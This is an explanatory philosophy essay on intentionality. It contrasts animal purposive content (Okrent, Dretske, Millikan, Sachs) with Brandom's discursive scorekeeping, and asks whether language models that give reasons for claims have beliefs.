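# Reason-giving, animal purpose and the question of whether AI systems have beliefs

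## What intentionality is, and the two kinds in dispute

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Paris has it, and so do a fear of wolves, a memory of last summer and the sentence "Paris is in France". Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest thing to a synonym. The word is easy to confuse with intending to act, which is only one of many states of mind that are about something. The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, claiming that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. He found the relation puzzling. Cleopatra cannot kiss a man who does not exist, yet a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains, the theories that followed Brentano have largely been attempts to explain that difference.

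Some philosophers hold that creatures who give and ask for reasons in language have a kind of intentionality that other animals lack, however cleverly those animals pursue their goals. Until recently, nobody could study reason-giving apart from an animal's life, because everyone who could defend a claim also ate, slept and moved about. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce claims, defences of those claims and retractions without living that way. An old question about animals and people therefore now also applies to machines: does a system that produces claims and reasons for them believe any of what it says?

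### Content and belief

When a person believes that the food is in the left box, the clause after "that" states what she believes, which philosophers call the propositional content of her belief. Hopes, fears and doubts can have the same content, but to believe it is to take it as true. A belief of this sort ordinarily shows up in both what she does and what she says. If she is hungry, she opens the left box, and if a friend asks where the food is, she answers "in the left one". Much of the dispute is over whether opening the box or giving the answer matters more to having the belief.

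Two marks of belief matter throughout. One is that a belief can be false. If a person believes that food is in the left box, and someone moves it while she is out of the room, she goes on believing that it is there, and she is wrong. This requirement excludes many things that carry information, such as smoke, which carries information about fire but is never mistaken about it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) treat the capacity for error as what separates a genuine representation from a mere causal effect or a reflex. Error also requires a standard that settles what the state was supposed to get right, and theories of intentionality differ over where that standard comes from.

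The other mark is that a belief presents its object under one description and not another. Suppose that the left box is also the box the keeper painted yesterday, but the person does not know this. She believes that the food is in the left box, but she does not believe that it is in the box the keeper painted. Kicking is different, because if she kicks the left box she kicks the painted one, whatever she knows. In the textbook example, somebody can rationally believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, because she has not learned that the two names refer to the same planet. Gottlob Frege explained this in 1892 by distinguishing a name's sense from its reference. The reference is the object, and the sense is the way the name presents that object, which determines which belief she has.

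In 1957 Roderick Chisholm combined both marks with a third, that the object need not exist, in a test for sentences that report intentional states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several counterexamples to using it as a test for intentionality in general. Knowing is as much about things as believing is, but nobody can know that the food is in the left box unless it is there. Swapping one description for another can also make a statement of natural law false, though such statements don't report anyone's mind. Even a compass, which nobody credits with beliefs, shows a weak form of the second mark. Its needle carries information about the North Pole but not about where polar bears live, though polar bears happen to live there. So the two marks are best used together, as features to look for in a belief, and neither proves that something is a belief.

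### The food in the left box

Here are four invented cases to compare, all involving this same content. A chimpanzee that has watched a keeper hide food reaches for the left box. A parrot says "the food is in the left box" because a trainer has rewarded it for making those sounds whenever food goes into that box. A person who saw the hiding asserts the same sentence to a friend. A language model, given a written account of the hiding and asked where the food is, outputs the same sentence.

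The last case depends on how engineers make such a system. A language model is an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical weights acquired through training, rather than on rules that somebody wrote, as in an ordinary program. In the first stage, the network processes text and computer code, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word or piece of a word. Given "To be or not to", it comes to favour "be". According to Millière and Buckner, the resulting model continues text plausibly but cannot reliably hold a conversation or follow an instruction. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of prompts with suitable responses and then on people's rankings of its own responses, which shift it toward the ones they prefer. The most advanced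 models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many now work with tools such as databases and other programs, so an output can trigger an action and the result can return to the model as new input.

It matters to the chimpanzee where the food is. If the box is empty, the chimpanzee's reach has failed by the standard of its own pursuit of the food, so it can try the other box. It cannot tell anyone that the food is there or say why it thinks so. It is also hard to tell from the reach alone whether the chimpanzee thinks of the box under any description, and if so, whether as "the left one," "the one the keeper touched," or just "that one."

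If the training went well, the parrot utters the sentence reliably, but the sentence has no connection with anything else the parrot does. The parrot does not treat it as ruling out "the food is in the right box", and cannot answer if someone asks how it knows. The parrot still has some intentionality, since it is an animal with purposes of its own. Those purposes concern the trainer's reward, and a whistle would have served them as well as the sentence, because the meaning of the English words plays no part in them.

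The person can go to the box and eat, as the chimpanzee can. Unlike the parrot, she can also say that she saw the keeper put the food there, point out that her friend need not check the right-hand box, and take the claim back if she learns that the keeper returned. She is responsible for the claim, so her friend can blame her if it was careless.

The language model is hard to classify because it resembles the person in conversation but otherwise resembles neither her nor the chimpanzee. It can cite the line in the account that supports its answer if a user challenges it, say which box to open, and withdraw the answer if the user adds that the keeper moved the food. How steadily models do this under pressure is an empirical question. But the model is not hungry and does not miss a meal if it is wrong.

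Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether such systems produce text mechanically, "like a parrot or a printer", or are genuinely conversing. The parrot in the example is a poor match for the model, which can produce many other sentences that bear on its first one. But the model's fluency could also lead us to overestimate it. Millière and Buckner warn against both errors. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because the first stage of training rewards only text prediction, the finished model does nothing but predict text. This inference mistakes the training objective for a full description of the system and ignores later training. A model can also give right answers for the wrong reasons, by exploiting some regularity in its training text, and then fail when someone makes a trivial change to the problem. A correct sentence about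 a box, or even a correct defence of it, is evidence of an ability but does not establish one.

If someone connected the model to a robot arm, the combined system might open the left box, find it empty and try the right one. That would look much more like the chimpanzee's behavior. Whether the system would then have a purpose, or would only be carrying out its designers' purpose, depends on what purposes are, and comparing the four cases is not enough to settle the question.

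### Purposive and discursive intentionality

Purposive intentionality is the aboutness shown in goal-directed behaviour that can miss its goal and be corrected. The chimpanzee's reach is the model case. In *Discursive and Somatic Intentionality* (2014), the philosopher Carl Sachs uses "somatic intentionality" for the directedness of a living body as it perceives things and deals with them. He takes the idea from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that our basic hold on the world is a matter of "I can" before it is a matter of "I think that". A cup on a table looks as if it has a far side because the perceiver could pick it up or walk round it, even if she forms no judgement about the far side. The standards involved are those of bodily skill, such as having a good enough grip or view, and Sachs calls them "habitual normativity" (Syndicate, *Symposium Introduction*,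 on Sachs's book). The evidence is careful description of human perception, which does not by itself show that chimpanzees have somatic intentionality. Sachs deals with animals more directly in a later paper, *In Defense of Picturing* (2018), which concerns the non-linguistic representations that animals use to navigate their surroundings. Theories of purpose disagree about how any such behaviour comes to be about a box in the first place.

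Discursive intentionality is the aboutness of claims and thoughts that can serve as reasons and can need reasons themselves, such as the person's assertion that the food is in the left box. "The food is in the left box" follows from "the keeper put it there and nobody has touched it since", rules out "both boxes are empty", and supports the advice to open the left box first. Sachs follows the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in holding that a sentence gets its meaning from relations of this kind to other sentences, not from a direct tie between each word and an object. A speaker who asserts the sentence becomes answerable for what follows from it and may have to defend it. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's approach, explains content through scorekeeping, in which speakers keep track of what each has claimed and is entitled to claim.

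Some philosophers deny that both of these are intentionality, and others deny that they differ in kind. Sellars, as Sachs reads him, recognised only the discursive kind. On that view, sensations cause us to make claims about the world but are not themselves about it, and the senses have only a "pseudo-intentionality" that people mistake for the real thing. If Sellars was right, the label "purposive intentionality" needs some defence before anyone can compare it with the discursive kind. Much early modern philosophy put perceiving and thinking on a single continuum, with no interesting difference in kind between them. Immanuel Kant rejected the continuum, and Sachs follows him. Sachs's main argument is that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine, whereas a perceived thing has its significance only against a background, so its significance cannot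 be settled before the background is added. Sachs adds that somatic intentionality relates a body to its actual surroundings, while discursive intentionality, as Sellars conceived it, consists of relations among claims. Both points depend on disputed theories, one of perception and one of meaning, and a reader who rejects Sellars's account of meaning will not be persuaded by the second.

A separate distinction concerns where aboutness comes from. Something has original intentionality if its aboutness doesn't come from another thinker's use or interpretation, and derived intentionality if it is about something only because thinkers use or interpret it in a certain way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives pictures, signposts and words as examples of things whose intentionality seems to derive from the minds that produce them. John Haugeland, John Searle and Jerry Fodor all made roughly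 this distinction, while Daniel Dennett denied that it is sharp. The parrot's English sentence clearly has derived intentionality. The model's sentence is harder to classify, because people wrote most of the text the model learned from, guided its later training with their judgements, and interpret the sentence when they read it.

### Three questions

Purposive and discursive intentionality differ in kind, in the sense that matters here, if having more and more of one would never amount to having the other. Animals have long been apparent examples of purpose without reason-giving. Language models are the first serious candidates for reason-giving without purpose. If they qualify, each kind can exist without the other, which would be stronger evidence of a difference in kind than the animal cases alone. But they will not qualify if reason-giving turns out to require an animal's purposes.

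The difference between the two kinds of intentionality might provide a test for belief in language models. People want such a test because they disagree about whether models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe views ranging from the claim that crediting a model with beliefs is a category error to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's argument that a model which answers questions has the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. A test based on discursive intentionality would examine what a speaker can do with a claim once someone challenges it. The test would need criteria, fixed beforehand, that a person meets and a parrot does not. It should not assume without argument that chimpanzees have no beliefs because they cannot talk.

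A critic could object to the test on the ground that a language model's intentionality is derived. A model might meet every challenge about the boxes as well as the person does, but the critic could still say that its reasons are recombined from other people's, and that they are about food and boxes only because humans wrote them and humans read them. If the critic is right, a perfect score on the test would be evidence about the people who wrote the text and would not settle whether the model believes anything.

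## How purposive behaviour in animals comes to be about something

Suppose the keeper moves the food from the left box to the right one while the chimpanzee is looking away. The chimpanzee reaches into the left box, finds nothing and tries the right one. Nobody has told it that it was wrong, and it has no words for thinking so. It still seems natural to call its first reach a mistake, and we can explain what makes it one without referring to language.

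The chimpanzee's goal is to get the food, and it adjusts its movements to achieve that. It walks round a log that blocks its way and pulls harder if the lid is stiff. The food cannot guide these movements, because it is hidden and no longer where the chimpanzee last saw it. So the chimpanzee must carry an inner state, left over from watching the keeper, that sends it left. Acting on that state will succeed only if the food is in the left box. Once the keeper has moved the food, the same state still sends the chimpanzee left, and it fails to get the food.

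A failed reach does not by itself show that the chimpanzee's inner state was wrong. If the lid had jammed, the chimpanzee would have gone hungry even though it was right about where the food was. Faced with a jammed lid, it keeps tugging or looks for a stick, so it changes its method but keeps the state that sent it left. If it opens the box and finds it empty, it changes that state and goes to the other box. This difference is a reason to think that the standard for a mistake is the chimpanzee's own, and not just one that an observer reads into its behaviour.

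The animal could still have learned the whole sequence by rote. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes a standard distinction between response behaviour, which associations can explain, and purposive action, which normally happens only when it fulfils the agent's purpose. A chimpanzee that had learned by rote to touch the left box and then the right might do so even just after a large meal. A single correction is therefore weak evidence of purpose, and varied corrections in situations new to the animal are much better evidence. Philosophers who accept roughly this picture disagree about what supplies the goal and the standard.

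### Goals before beliefs

In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* (2010), the American philosopher Mark Okrent asks how a lion differs from an iron bar, given that both respond to their surroundings. The bar responds more reliably. It rusts whenever there is water vapour about, while a lion may respond to a buffalo by crouching, circling or, if she is sleepy, doing nothing. Okrent's answer is that a response is a sign of perception only if it serves a goal of the thing that responds. A hunting lion who perceives that the buffalo is upwind crouches in the long grass, and one who perceives that it is downwind may circle instead. The buffalo's position as she perceives it, together with what she wants, explains these movements. Its actual position cannot explain them, because she sometimes gets it wrong and sometimes isn't hunting.

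This would go in a circle if having a goal meant thinking of one, so Okrent defines acting for the sake of something without mentioning thought. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Animals*, a review of his 2007 book of that name, quotes the definition. For the chimpanzee it comes to something like this. The chimpanzee reaches into the box for the sake of getting food if:

- chimpanzees have an intrinsic goal, such as staying alive;
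- they typically achieve that goal by first getting food, and get food by doing things like reaching into boxes;
- this chimpanzee is reaching because it is at the stage of its life process at which chimpanzees do that.

A plant or a wasp can have goals in this sense without having any beliefs. Okrent reserves beliefs and desires for animals that act flexibly in new conditions and correct their mistakes. The content of a desire is the goal that it helps to explain, and the content of a belief is the condition under which the action would succeed. The chimpanzee's reach would succeed if the food were in the left box, so the chimpanzee believes that the food is there. Okrent also finds the second mark of belief here, that it presents its object under one description and not another. A lion wants a piece of poisoned meat as meat and not as poison, because eating meat, unlike eating poison, is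 part of how lions stay alive.

Garson, in a review of Okrent's later book *Nature and Normativity*, objects that far too many things have goals by this sort of standard. The book describes an organism as a system that is kept going by its parts and adjusts to changes around it so as to keep going. A candle flame does this too, since it shifts and keeps burning when someone blows on it gently, but there is no right or wrong way for a flame to behave. Garson adds that if a mouse always defecates after eating cheese, behaviour aimed at the cheese would also count as aimed at defecating.

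Okrent's requirement that believers correct their mistakes rules out beliefs in a candle flame, but Garson asks whether the flame has goals at all. Jonathan Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* contains a better answer, developed for thermostats. Bennett holds that something has a genuine goal only if that goal unites a range of behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers. One physical account covers everything a thermostat does, and the same seems true of the flame. The chimpanzee walks round the log, tugs at the lid and fetches a stick, and these actions have nothing mechanical in common and go together only as ways of getting the food. However, this makes having a goal depend on which explanations work best. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly worries that the beliefs and desires Okrent attributes to animals might be only part of how humans explain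 them.

Okrent also argues that reason-giving depends on goals. Following a rule cannot always mean consulting a statement of the rule, because there is more than one way to apply any statement, and choosing between them would take another rule. Sellars and Brandom avoid this regress by proposing that members of a group correct one another's behaviour before anyone can state a rule. Okrent replies that such correction works by reward and punishment, and that only a creature that wants or needs something can be rewarded. He concludes that only creatures with goals can follow rules. The argument is most convincing as an account of how a community of animals could first have acquired rules. It is less clear that it applies to anything that might pick up the practice later in some other way.

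### Content from function

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske explain what an animal's inner states are about by the functions of those states, not by the goals of the whole animal. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to do so. In their view, an inner state can be false in much the way a heart can be faulty. This approach is called teleosemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes its task as completing the sentence "R has the content C because…" without relying on words that already involve meaning or thought. Most of its defenders take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or another natural process of selection, selected it to do.

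Dretske begins with signs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone has pressed the button. If a short circuit sets it off, nobody has pressed the button and the ring indicates nothing of the kind, so indication alone leaves no room for error. Yet people do take the faulty ring to mean that someone is at the door, because telling them so is the bell's job. As Feser (2010) explains, the bell gets its job from its users, and Dretske wanted functions that come from no user, which he looked for in biological need. His condition has a simple form:

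*R means that p if R has the function of indicating that p.*

Dretske also has an account, set out by Stich, of how an individual animal can acquire such a function by learning. In the chimpanzee's case, a brain state might at first indicate that there is food in a box without making the animal do anything. Reaching at those moments would get it food, and conditioning would link the state to the movement. The state would then cause reaching because it indicates food, so indicating food would have become its function. Since such a state also helps to shape behaviour, Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a proto-belief.

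In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that this combination of correlation and function fails. One difficulty for any such theory is that a useful signal need not be reliable. When a rabbit bolts at every rustle, there is usually no fox. But bolting needlessly does it little harm, while staying put when there is a fox can get it killed, so selection can favour a state that usually occurs when no fox is there.

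Millikan's version copes better with the rabbit, because she looks at what uses the state instead of what causes it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains the idea with monkeys that respond to one another's calls. The monkey that calls is the "producer" and the monkey that responds is the "consumer". The call is true in the circumstance in which the consumer's response would suit its survival. Within one animal, the perceptual system is the producer and the systems that control movement are the consumers. The condition then becomes:

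*R means that p if p is the circumstance in which the behaviour that R prompts would have the effect for which selection favoured it.*

Bolting saves a rabbit when there is a predator about. So the rabbit's state means that there is one, however often that is false.

The two conditions can give different answers for the same creature. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In northern waters this leads them north and downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, gives the Dretskean reading of the magnet's state as "north" and the Millikanian one as "away from oxygen". If someone moves the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, following the magnet takes them up towards the surface, where the oxygen kills them. The magnet's state is then still true on the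 Dretskean reading but false on the Millikanian one.

Tyler Burge thinks the whole approach confuses two kinds of success, as Alessandra Buccella and Alison Springle report in Syndicate's *Two Connected Philosophical Puzzles*, a symposium on Sachs's book. Biological functions are practical, so they succeed when the behaviour helps the animal. Burge thinks representing correctly is a different function, which the science of perception has found in perceptual systems. The rabbit example supports him up to a point, since a system that produces mostly false alarms may still do everything the animal needs it to do to survive.

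### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

Frogs snap at passing flies and also at pellets that someone sends past them. Bergman uses "R" for the inner state that links seeing to snapping, and says it might represent a fly, food, or only a small, dark, moving object. R does not seem to represent pellets, even if pellets reliably cause it. If R meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or pellet", and a frog that snapped at a pellet would not be wrong.

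Function seems to help settle what the frog's snapping is about, because its ancestors did not live on pellets. But where they lived, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly and nearly every fly was food, so a frog that snapped at one usually snapped at all three. Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that selection cannot favour one of these descriptions over another. A frog that represented flies would have eaten the same meals as one that represented small dark things. PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* treats this indeterminacy as the main objection to these theories.

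Millikan can reply that only some descriptions of what the frog catches explain its success. Snapping kept the frog's ancestors alive because what they caught fed them, and its being dark made no difference once they had swallowed it. So R means that there is food, and a snap at a pellet is a mistake. R does not mean that there is a fly, because a beetle would have fed them just as well. This is a good answer to Fodor, because "it was nutritious" and "it was dark" are different explanations even when both are true of every meal. But it credits the frog with a content that its eyes cannot pick out. The frog cannot tell a pellet from food before it snaps, and in the usual account it will snap at the next pellet too.

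Karen Neander instead bases the meaning of R on the system that produces it. The frog's visual system gets the frog fed by responding to things of a certain size and motion, so R means that there is a small dark moving thing. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly but had bad luck. This fits the way scientists describe the frog's visual system, and it still allows for error, since R could be false if damage made it fire at something large and motionless. But Neander has to give up the judgement that the frog is wrong about the pellet, which made the case an attractive example of error.

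Perhaps R has no content as exact as any of these English phrases. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* opposes that conclusion, partly because the same reasoning might imply that many states in human brains lack the determinate contents that cognitive scientists attribute to them. That is a serious worry about human vision, but it matters less for the frog, because R's content can be indeterminate between "fly", "food" and "small dark thing" and still exclude other things, such as the weather.

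A chimpanzee's behaviour gives us more evidence of what its inner state is about than a frog's does. If the keeper replaces the food with a stone painted to look like fruit, and the chimpanzee picks it up, drops it and looks in the other box, then "food" describes what it was after better than "thing that looks like fruit". If the keeper switches the boxes in full view and the chimpanzee follows the food, its inner state concerns where the food is and not just a place on its left. So correction helps to settle what a state is about, as well as whether it is about anything. It doesn't settle this completely, and Okrent himself, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks that mental contents are much vaguer without language.

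### Norms in bodily habit

Sachs bases his standard of correctness on "perceptual norms that in turn reside in bodily habits" (his 2014 book, as quoted in Syndicate), rather than on survival. When someone picks up an empty carton that looks full, her arm flies upwards. Her arm had prepared for a weight, and by that standard the lift was wrong before she had formed any judgement about the carton. The chimpanzee's reach is wrong in the same way when its hand, already shaped to grip a piece of fruit, closes on nothing.

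Merleau-Ponty draws partly on the case of Schneider, who after a brain injury could grasp his own nose but could not point to it on request. Merleau-Ponty concluded that the body's hold on things differs from a thinker's knowledge of where they are. Sachs discusses a challenge from Rasmus Jensen, who suggests that the injury might have broken up a single capacity in which movement and thought normally work together, rather than exposed a separate layer beneath thought. Sachs grants that movement and thought are equally basic in explaining human perception, but denies that the body's intentionality derives from that of thought.

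Sachs therefore counts both discursive and bodily intentionality as original. Brandom holds that only communities have original intentionality, because propositional content comes from the way their members treat one another's claims. If that is true of all intentionality, a hand's reach for a cup is about the cup only because people who make claims describe it that way. Sachs answers that discursive intentionality comes first in the order of understanding, since philosophers arrived at the idea of bodily intentionality by noticing what their accounts of judgement left out. But he places bodily intentionality first in the order of being, since animals were finding their way about before any of them could talk, and every infant does the same before learning to talk.

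The distinction refutes one bad argument, that having somatic intentionality must take language because describing it does. It does not prove that bodily skill is about anything, since digestion also came before language and is not about anything. To argue that bodily skill is about something, Sachs relies on Merleau-Ponty's descriptions of perception. Buccella and Springle object in Syndicate that a primitive sense of right and wrong in the living body is more mysterious than biological function. Sachs replies that he was trying to clarify the concept of intentionality, and agrees that he still has to explain how it fits into nature. He could perhaps borrow an explanation from Okrent or Millikan, though Millikan explains the meaning of sentences on the same biological model as perception and sees no break between the two.

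Sachs has also changed his mind about how the two kinds of intentionality fit together. Mark Lance objected that if they were distinct capacities, every perceptual judgement would be like chessboxing, a sport that alternates rounds of chess and boxing. Sachs accepted that this refuted the account in his book, and now prefers to speak of two dimensions of intentionality. The two can still differ in kind, in the way that a box's width can increase without its height increasing.

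### What purposive content lacks

A person who believes that the food is in the left box can act on that content, but she can also deny it, generalise from it to the thought that the keeper always uses the left box, or use it as a premise.

The chimpanzee's behaviour doesn't clearly show denial. When it leaves the empty box, it may only have lost the state that led it there. One can stop believing that the food is in the left box without coming to believe that it isn't there, as happens when someone forgets where she put something. Sachs, following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, thinks that great apes have a "proto-negation" and can rule out one alternative to arrive at another. Joseph Rouse thinks that animals track things robustly and respond flexibly but have no conceptual content. The dispute depends partly on experiments with apes.

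Generality involves more than one ability. Someone who can think that the food is in the left box can also think that a stone is in it, or that the food is under the log, by recombining the parts of the thought. Millikan's most primitive states don't allow this. She calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, because they describe and direct at once, so the frog's R would mean both "food there" and "snap". But she thinks that some creatures have separate representations for describing and directing, as Syndicate explains. A chimpanzee that could use the same information to find food today and to keep a rival from it tomorrow would be some way towards recombining. Thinking about all cases at once is a further ability, and none of these accounts explains it by itself. A habit of trying left boxes first can produce much the same behaviour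 as the thought that the food is always on the left, although a single exception refutes the thought and only weakens the habit.

Whether an animal can use a content as a premise depends on what using a premise involves. Brandom thinks that offering a reason is making an assertion, so when people explain an animal's behaviour by its reasons, they supply those reasons themselves. Okrent replies with the example of his dog, which drops a toy at his feet and nuzzles him until he throws it. He argues that it is appropriate to explain this by what the dog wants and believes, and that it would be even if nobody had ever been around to do so. If a premise only has to guide action together with a desire, then the chimpanzee's state can be one.

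The person can also conclude from the food being in the left box that the keeper lied to her about the right one, even when she isn't hungry and has no plans for either box. Okrent doesn't claim that his dog can do this, and on Sachs's account even Tomasello's apes reason only to satisfy their goals.

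## How giving and asking for reasons produces content

A person who wants nothing from either box can still treat the fact that the food is in the left one as evidence that the keeper lied. Sellars used the term "space of reasons" for the setting in which one thing counts as a reason for another. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argued that when we say that someone knows something, we are placing her state among the things that people can justify and can use to justify something else, rather than describing what is going on inside her.

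Owning a bicycle is similar in that it consists in what the owner may do with the bicycle and what other people may not, so nobody could find the ownership by inspecting the bicycle. Suppose two people say the food is in the left box, one because she watched the keeper and the other as a guess. They use the same words and would open the same box, but only the witness knows where the food is, because the guesser has no good answer to "how do you know?"

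One could accept this about knowledge and still think the witness and the guesser share a belief whose content comes from something else, perhaps biological function. Sellars and Brandom go further and hold that a sentence's role in giving and asking for reasons also determines what it means, so nobody could believe that the food is in the left box unless that belief supported some claims and ruled out others. Brandom has developed this view in the most detail, and he often introduces it with the example of a parrot.

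### The parrot that recognises red

Wanderer's *Parrots* begins with a question Brandom has asked several times, about how a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. Brandom thinks the parrot lacks conceptual understanding, which he calls "sapience". The difference can't be reliability, since the parrot may be right as often as the person, and it need not be awareness, since the parrot sees colours too. Brandom calls the awareness that people share with other animals "sentience".

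On Brandom's reading of Sellars, observing that something is red requires two things. The first is a reliable disposition to respond differently to red things, which people share with parrots and even with artefacts. For Sellars's purposes, it doesn't matter whether whatever has this disposition feels anything. The second is a grasp of what the response is a reason for, such as the claim "that's coloured". A parrot that merely responds to red things lacks this grasp, as did the parrot trained to say where the food is.

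The trainer could also teach the parrot to add "so it's coloured". The bird would then have two noises instead of one, and it is hard to see why a hundred more would make it understand any of them. Brandom answers that when the person goes from "red" to "coloured", she and the people around her treat the step as one she ought to accept. If she calls the same thing red and then green all over, they will expect her to give up one of the claims, and if she won't, they will stop relying on her. So the account has to describe what people do when they hold one another to their claims.

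### Commitment, entitlement and the score

In Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment. She makes herself answerable for the claim and licenses other people to rely on it, and they can always question whether she is entitled to it. Brandom (2018) says that understanding an utterance means knowing what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it.

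A speaker who is committed to a claim is also committed to its consequences. Someone who says that a ball is scarlet is committed to its being red, whether or not she has thought about it. Being entitled to some claims can also entitle a speaker to others, though she can lose this further entitlement if circumstances are unusual. *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (Simonelli, 2023) gives the example of a speaker who is entitled to "It is day" and "We are outside", and so, other things being equal, to "The lighting is good". She would lose her entitlement to the last claim in thick fog. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one prevents a speaker from being entitled to the other. She may still be committed to both, as people with muddled opinions often are.

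Entitlement can also pass from person to person. If B repeats something because A said it, and someone asks B how she knows, she can refer them to A. Most claims need no such defense, since people normally treat one another as entitled to their claims until there is a reason not to. A challenger supplies a reason, typically by making a claim that is incompatible with the original or undermines its support. The challenger must defend that claim too, so nobody can stop every conversation by repeatedly asking "how do you know?" The challenged speaker can give a reason, refer the challenger to someone else or withdraw the claim.

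Everyone in the conversation keeps track of these changes for everyone else. Brandom takes the idea of a conversational score from the philosopher David Lewis, who compared conversation to baseball, but Brandom's version has no official scorer. Suppose A, B and C are looking at a ball in a shop. B assumes the shop's lamp gives ordinary white light. C believes the lamp gives red light and that somebody swapped the balls at noon.

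| Turn | B's score for A | C's score for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A: "The ball is red." | Committed to "red" and "coloured". Entitled, because A can see it. | Same commitments. Not entitled, because the light is red. |
| 2. B: "Then it isn't the green one from the set." | Committed to this too. Entitled. | Committed to this too. Not entitled. |
| 3. C: "The lamp is red. A white ball would look the same." | Still committed. No longer entitled. | Still committed. Not entitled. |
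| 4. A: "I saw it outside this morning, in daylight." | Still committed. Entitled again. | Still committed. Not entitled, because of the swap. |
| 5. C: "Somebody swapped the balls at noon." | Still committed. No longer entitled. | No change. |
| 6. A: "Then I take it back." | No longer committed to "red" or to what followed from it. | The same. |

B and C hear the same words throughout and agree about what follows from "the ball is red", but they disagree at turns 1 and 4 about whether A may say it, because each combines what A says with what they already believe. At turn 2, both hold A to a claim that A has never made. B also made that claim, on A's authority, so when A withdraws, B has to withdraw the claim or find another reason for it.

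At turn 6, A could have defended the claim, say by pointing to a scratch that was on the ball in the morning. Instead, A withdraws the claim without denying it. Taking back "the ball is red" removes a commitment, whereas saying "the ball isn't red" would add one that A would also have to defend. This difference wasn't clear when the chimpanzee left the empty box.

The table also shows how Brandom interprets Sellars's remark about knowledge. At turn 4, B treats A as knowing that the ball is red, which involves taking A to be committed to the claim, taking A to be entitled to it, and accepting the claim herself. These correspond to the belief, justification and truth of the traditional definition of knowledge. C attributes the commitment but not the entitlement, so in C's score A doesn't know. C's score could be wrong, since the lamp may be white and the story about the swap may be false.

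Brandom compared commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison cannot be right, and doubts whether commitment is normative at all. The ball example gives some support to the first complaint. People usually count an action as permitted if there is no obligation not to do it. Before A looks at the ball, A isn't committed to its being any other colour, but that doesn't entitle A to say that it is red. Entitlement to a claim generally requires some positive standing, even if nobody has asked about it yet. The account can do without the comparison if there is another way to explain what a commitment is.

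A more serious worry is that keeping score looks like thinking. If B has to believe that A is committed to something, the account explains the content of A's claim by the content of B's belief, which itself needs explaining. Brandom answers that scorekeeping is fundamentally a practical skill. B treats A as entitled by relying on what A says, and withdraws that entitlement by ceasing to rely on it, and she can do this without having words such as "commitment". Brandom describes his general aim as explaining knowing that something is so in terms of knowing how to do something. This avoids being circular only if we can describe the skill without mentioning what B thinks. An outsider who watched B nod at turn 4 and frown at turn 5 would find it hard to describe what she was doing without attributing thoughts about the ball to her.

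### Inferences that are good because of their content

Most of the inferences in the shop example don't depend on logic. "The ball is scarlet" supports "the ball is red" because of what the two colour words mean. Sellars called such inferences material, and contrasted them with formal inferences, which stay good whatever words replace the non-logical ones. Brandom's *Articulating the Structure of Reasons* gives the example of inferring from "Berkeley is to the West of Pittsburgh" that Pittsburgh is to the east of Berkeley. Adding a premise, such as "if one place is west of another, the other is east of it", can always make such an inference formally valid. But someone who didn't already treat the original inference as good would have no reason to accept that premise.

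Material inferences can also fail when someone adds a premise. "Tweety is a bird" is a good reason to think that Tweety flies, until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. The score table has the same pattern. "It looks red" supports "it is red", but not once we add that the lamp is red. Adding that the ball looked red in daylight this morning restores the support, and adding the swap at noon removes it again. This cannot happen in standard logic, where a valid argument stays valid whatever premises one adds.

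In a 2024 book with Ulf Hlobil, Brandom works out a formal theory of content that allows for such reversals. It begins with a stock of sentences and every possible pair ⟨Γ, Δ⟩, where Γ is a set of premises and Δ a set of conclusions. Some of these pairs are good implications, and *I* is the set of all the good ones. For any pair, good or bad, one can ask which additions would make it good or keep it good:

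*Range of ⟨Γ, Δ⟩ = every pair ⟨X, Y⟩ such that ⟨Γ ∪ X, Δ ∪ Y⟩ is in I.*

The content of a sentence then depends on two of these ranges, one with the sentence as the only premise and one with it as the only conclusion. Roughly, the first covers what the sentence would help to show, and the second covers what would help to show it. If "red" is the premise, adding "coloured" as a conclusion produces a good implication, so that addition belongs to the range. An implication with incompatible premises also counts as good, even with no conclusion, so adding "green" to the premises belongs to the range for "red" too.

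In this system, putting "not" in front of a sentence exchanges its role as a premise and its role as a conclusion. Since "green" and "red" are incompatible, "green" implies "not red". The word "if" lets a speaker state that one claim follows from another. B can treat A as bound by "it isn't the green one" before she has either word. Once she has both, she can say "if it's red, it isn't the green one", and C can dispute that inference. According to Brandom, logical words are for stating inferences so that people can dispute them, and proving theorems with them is less important.

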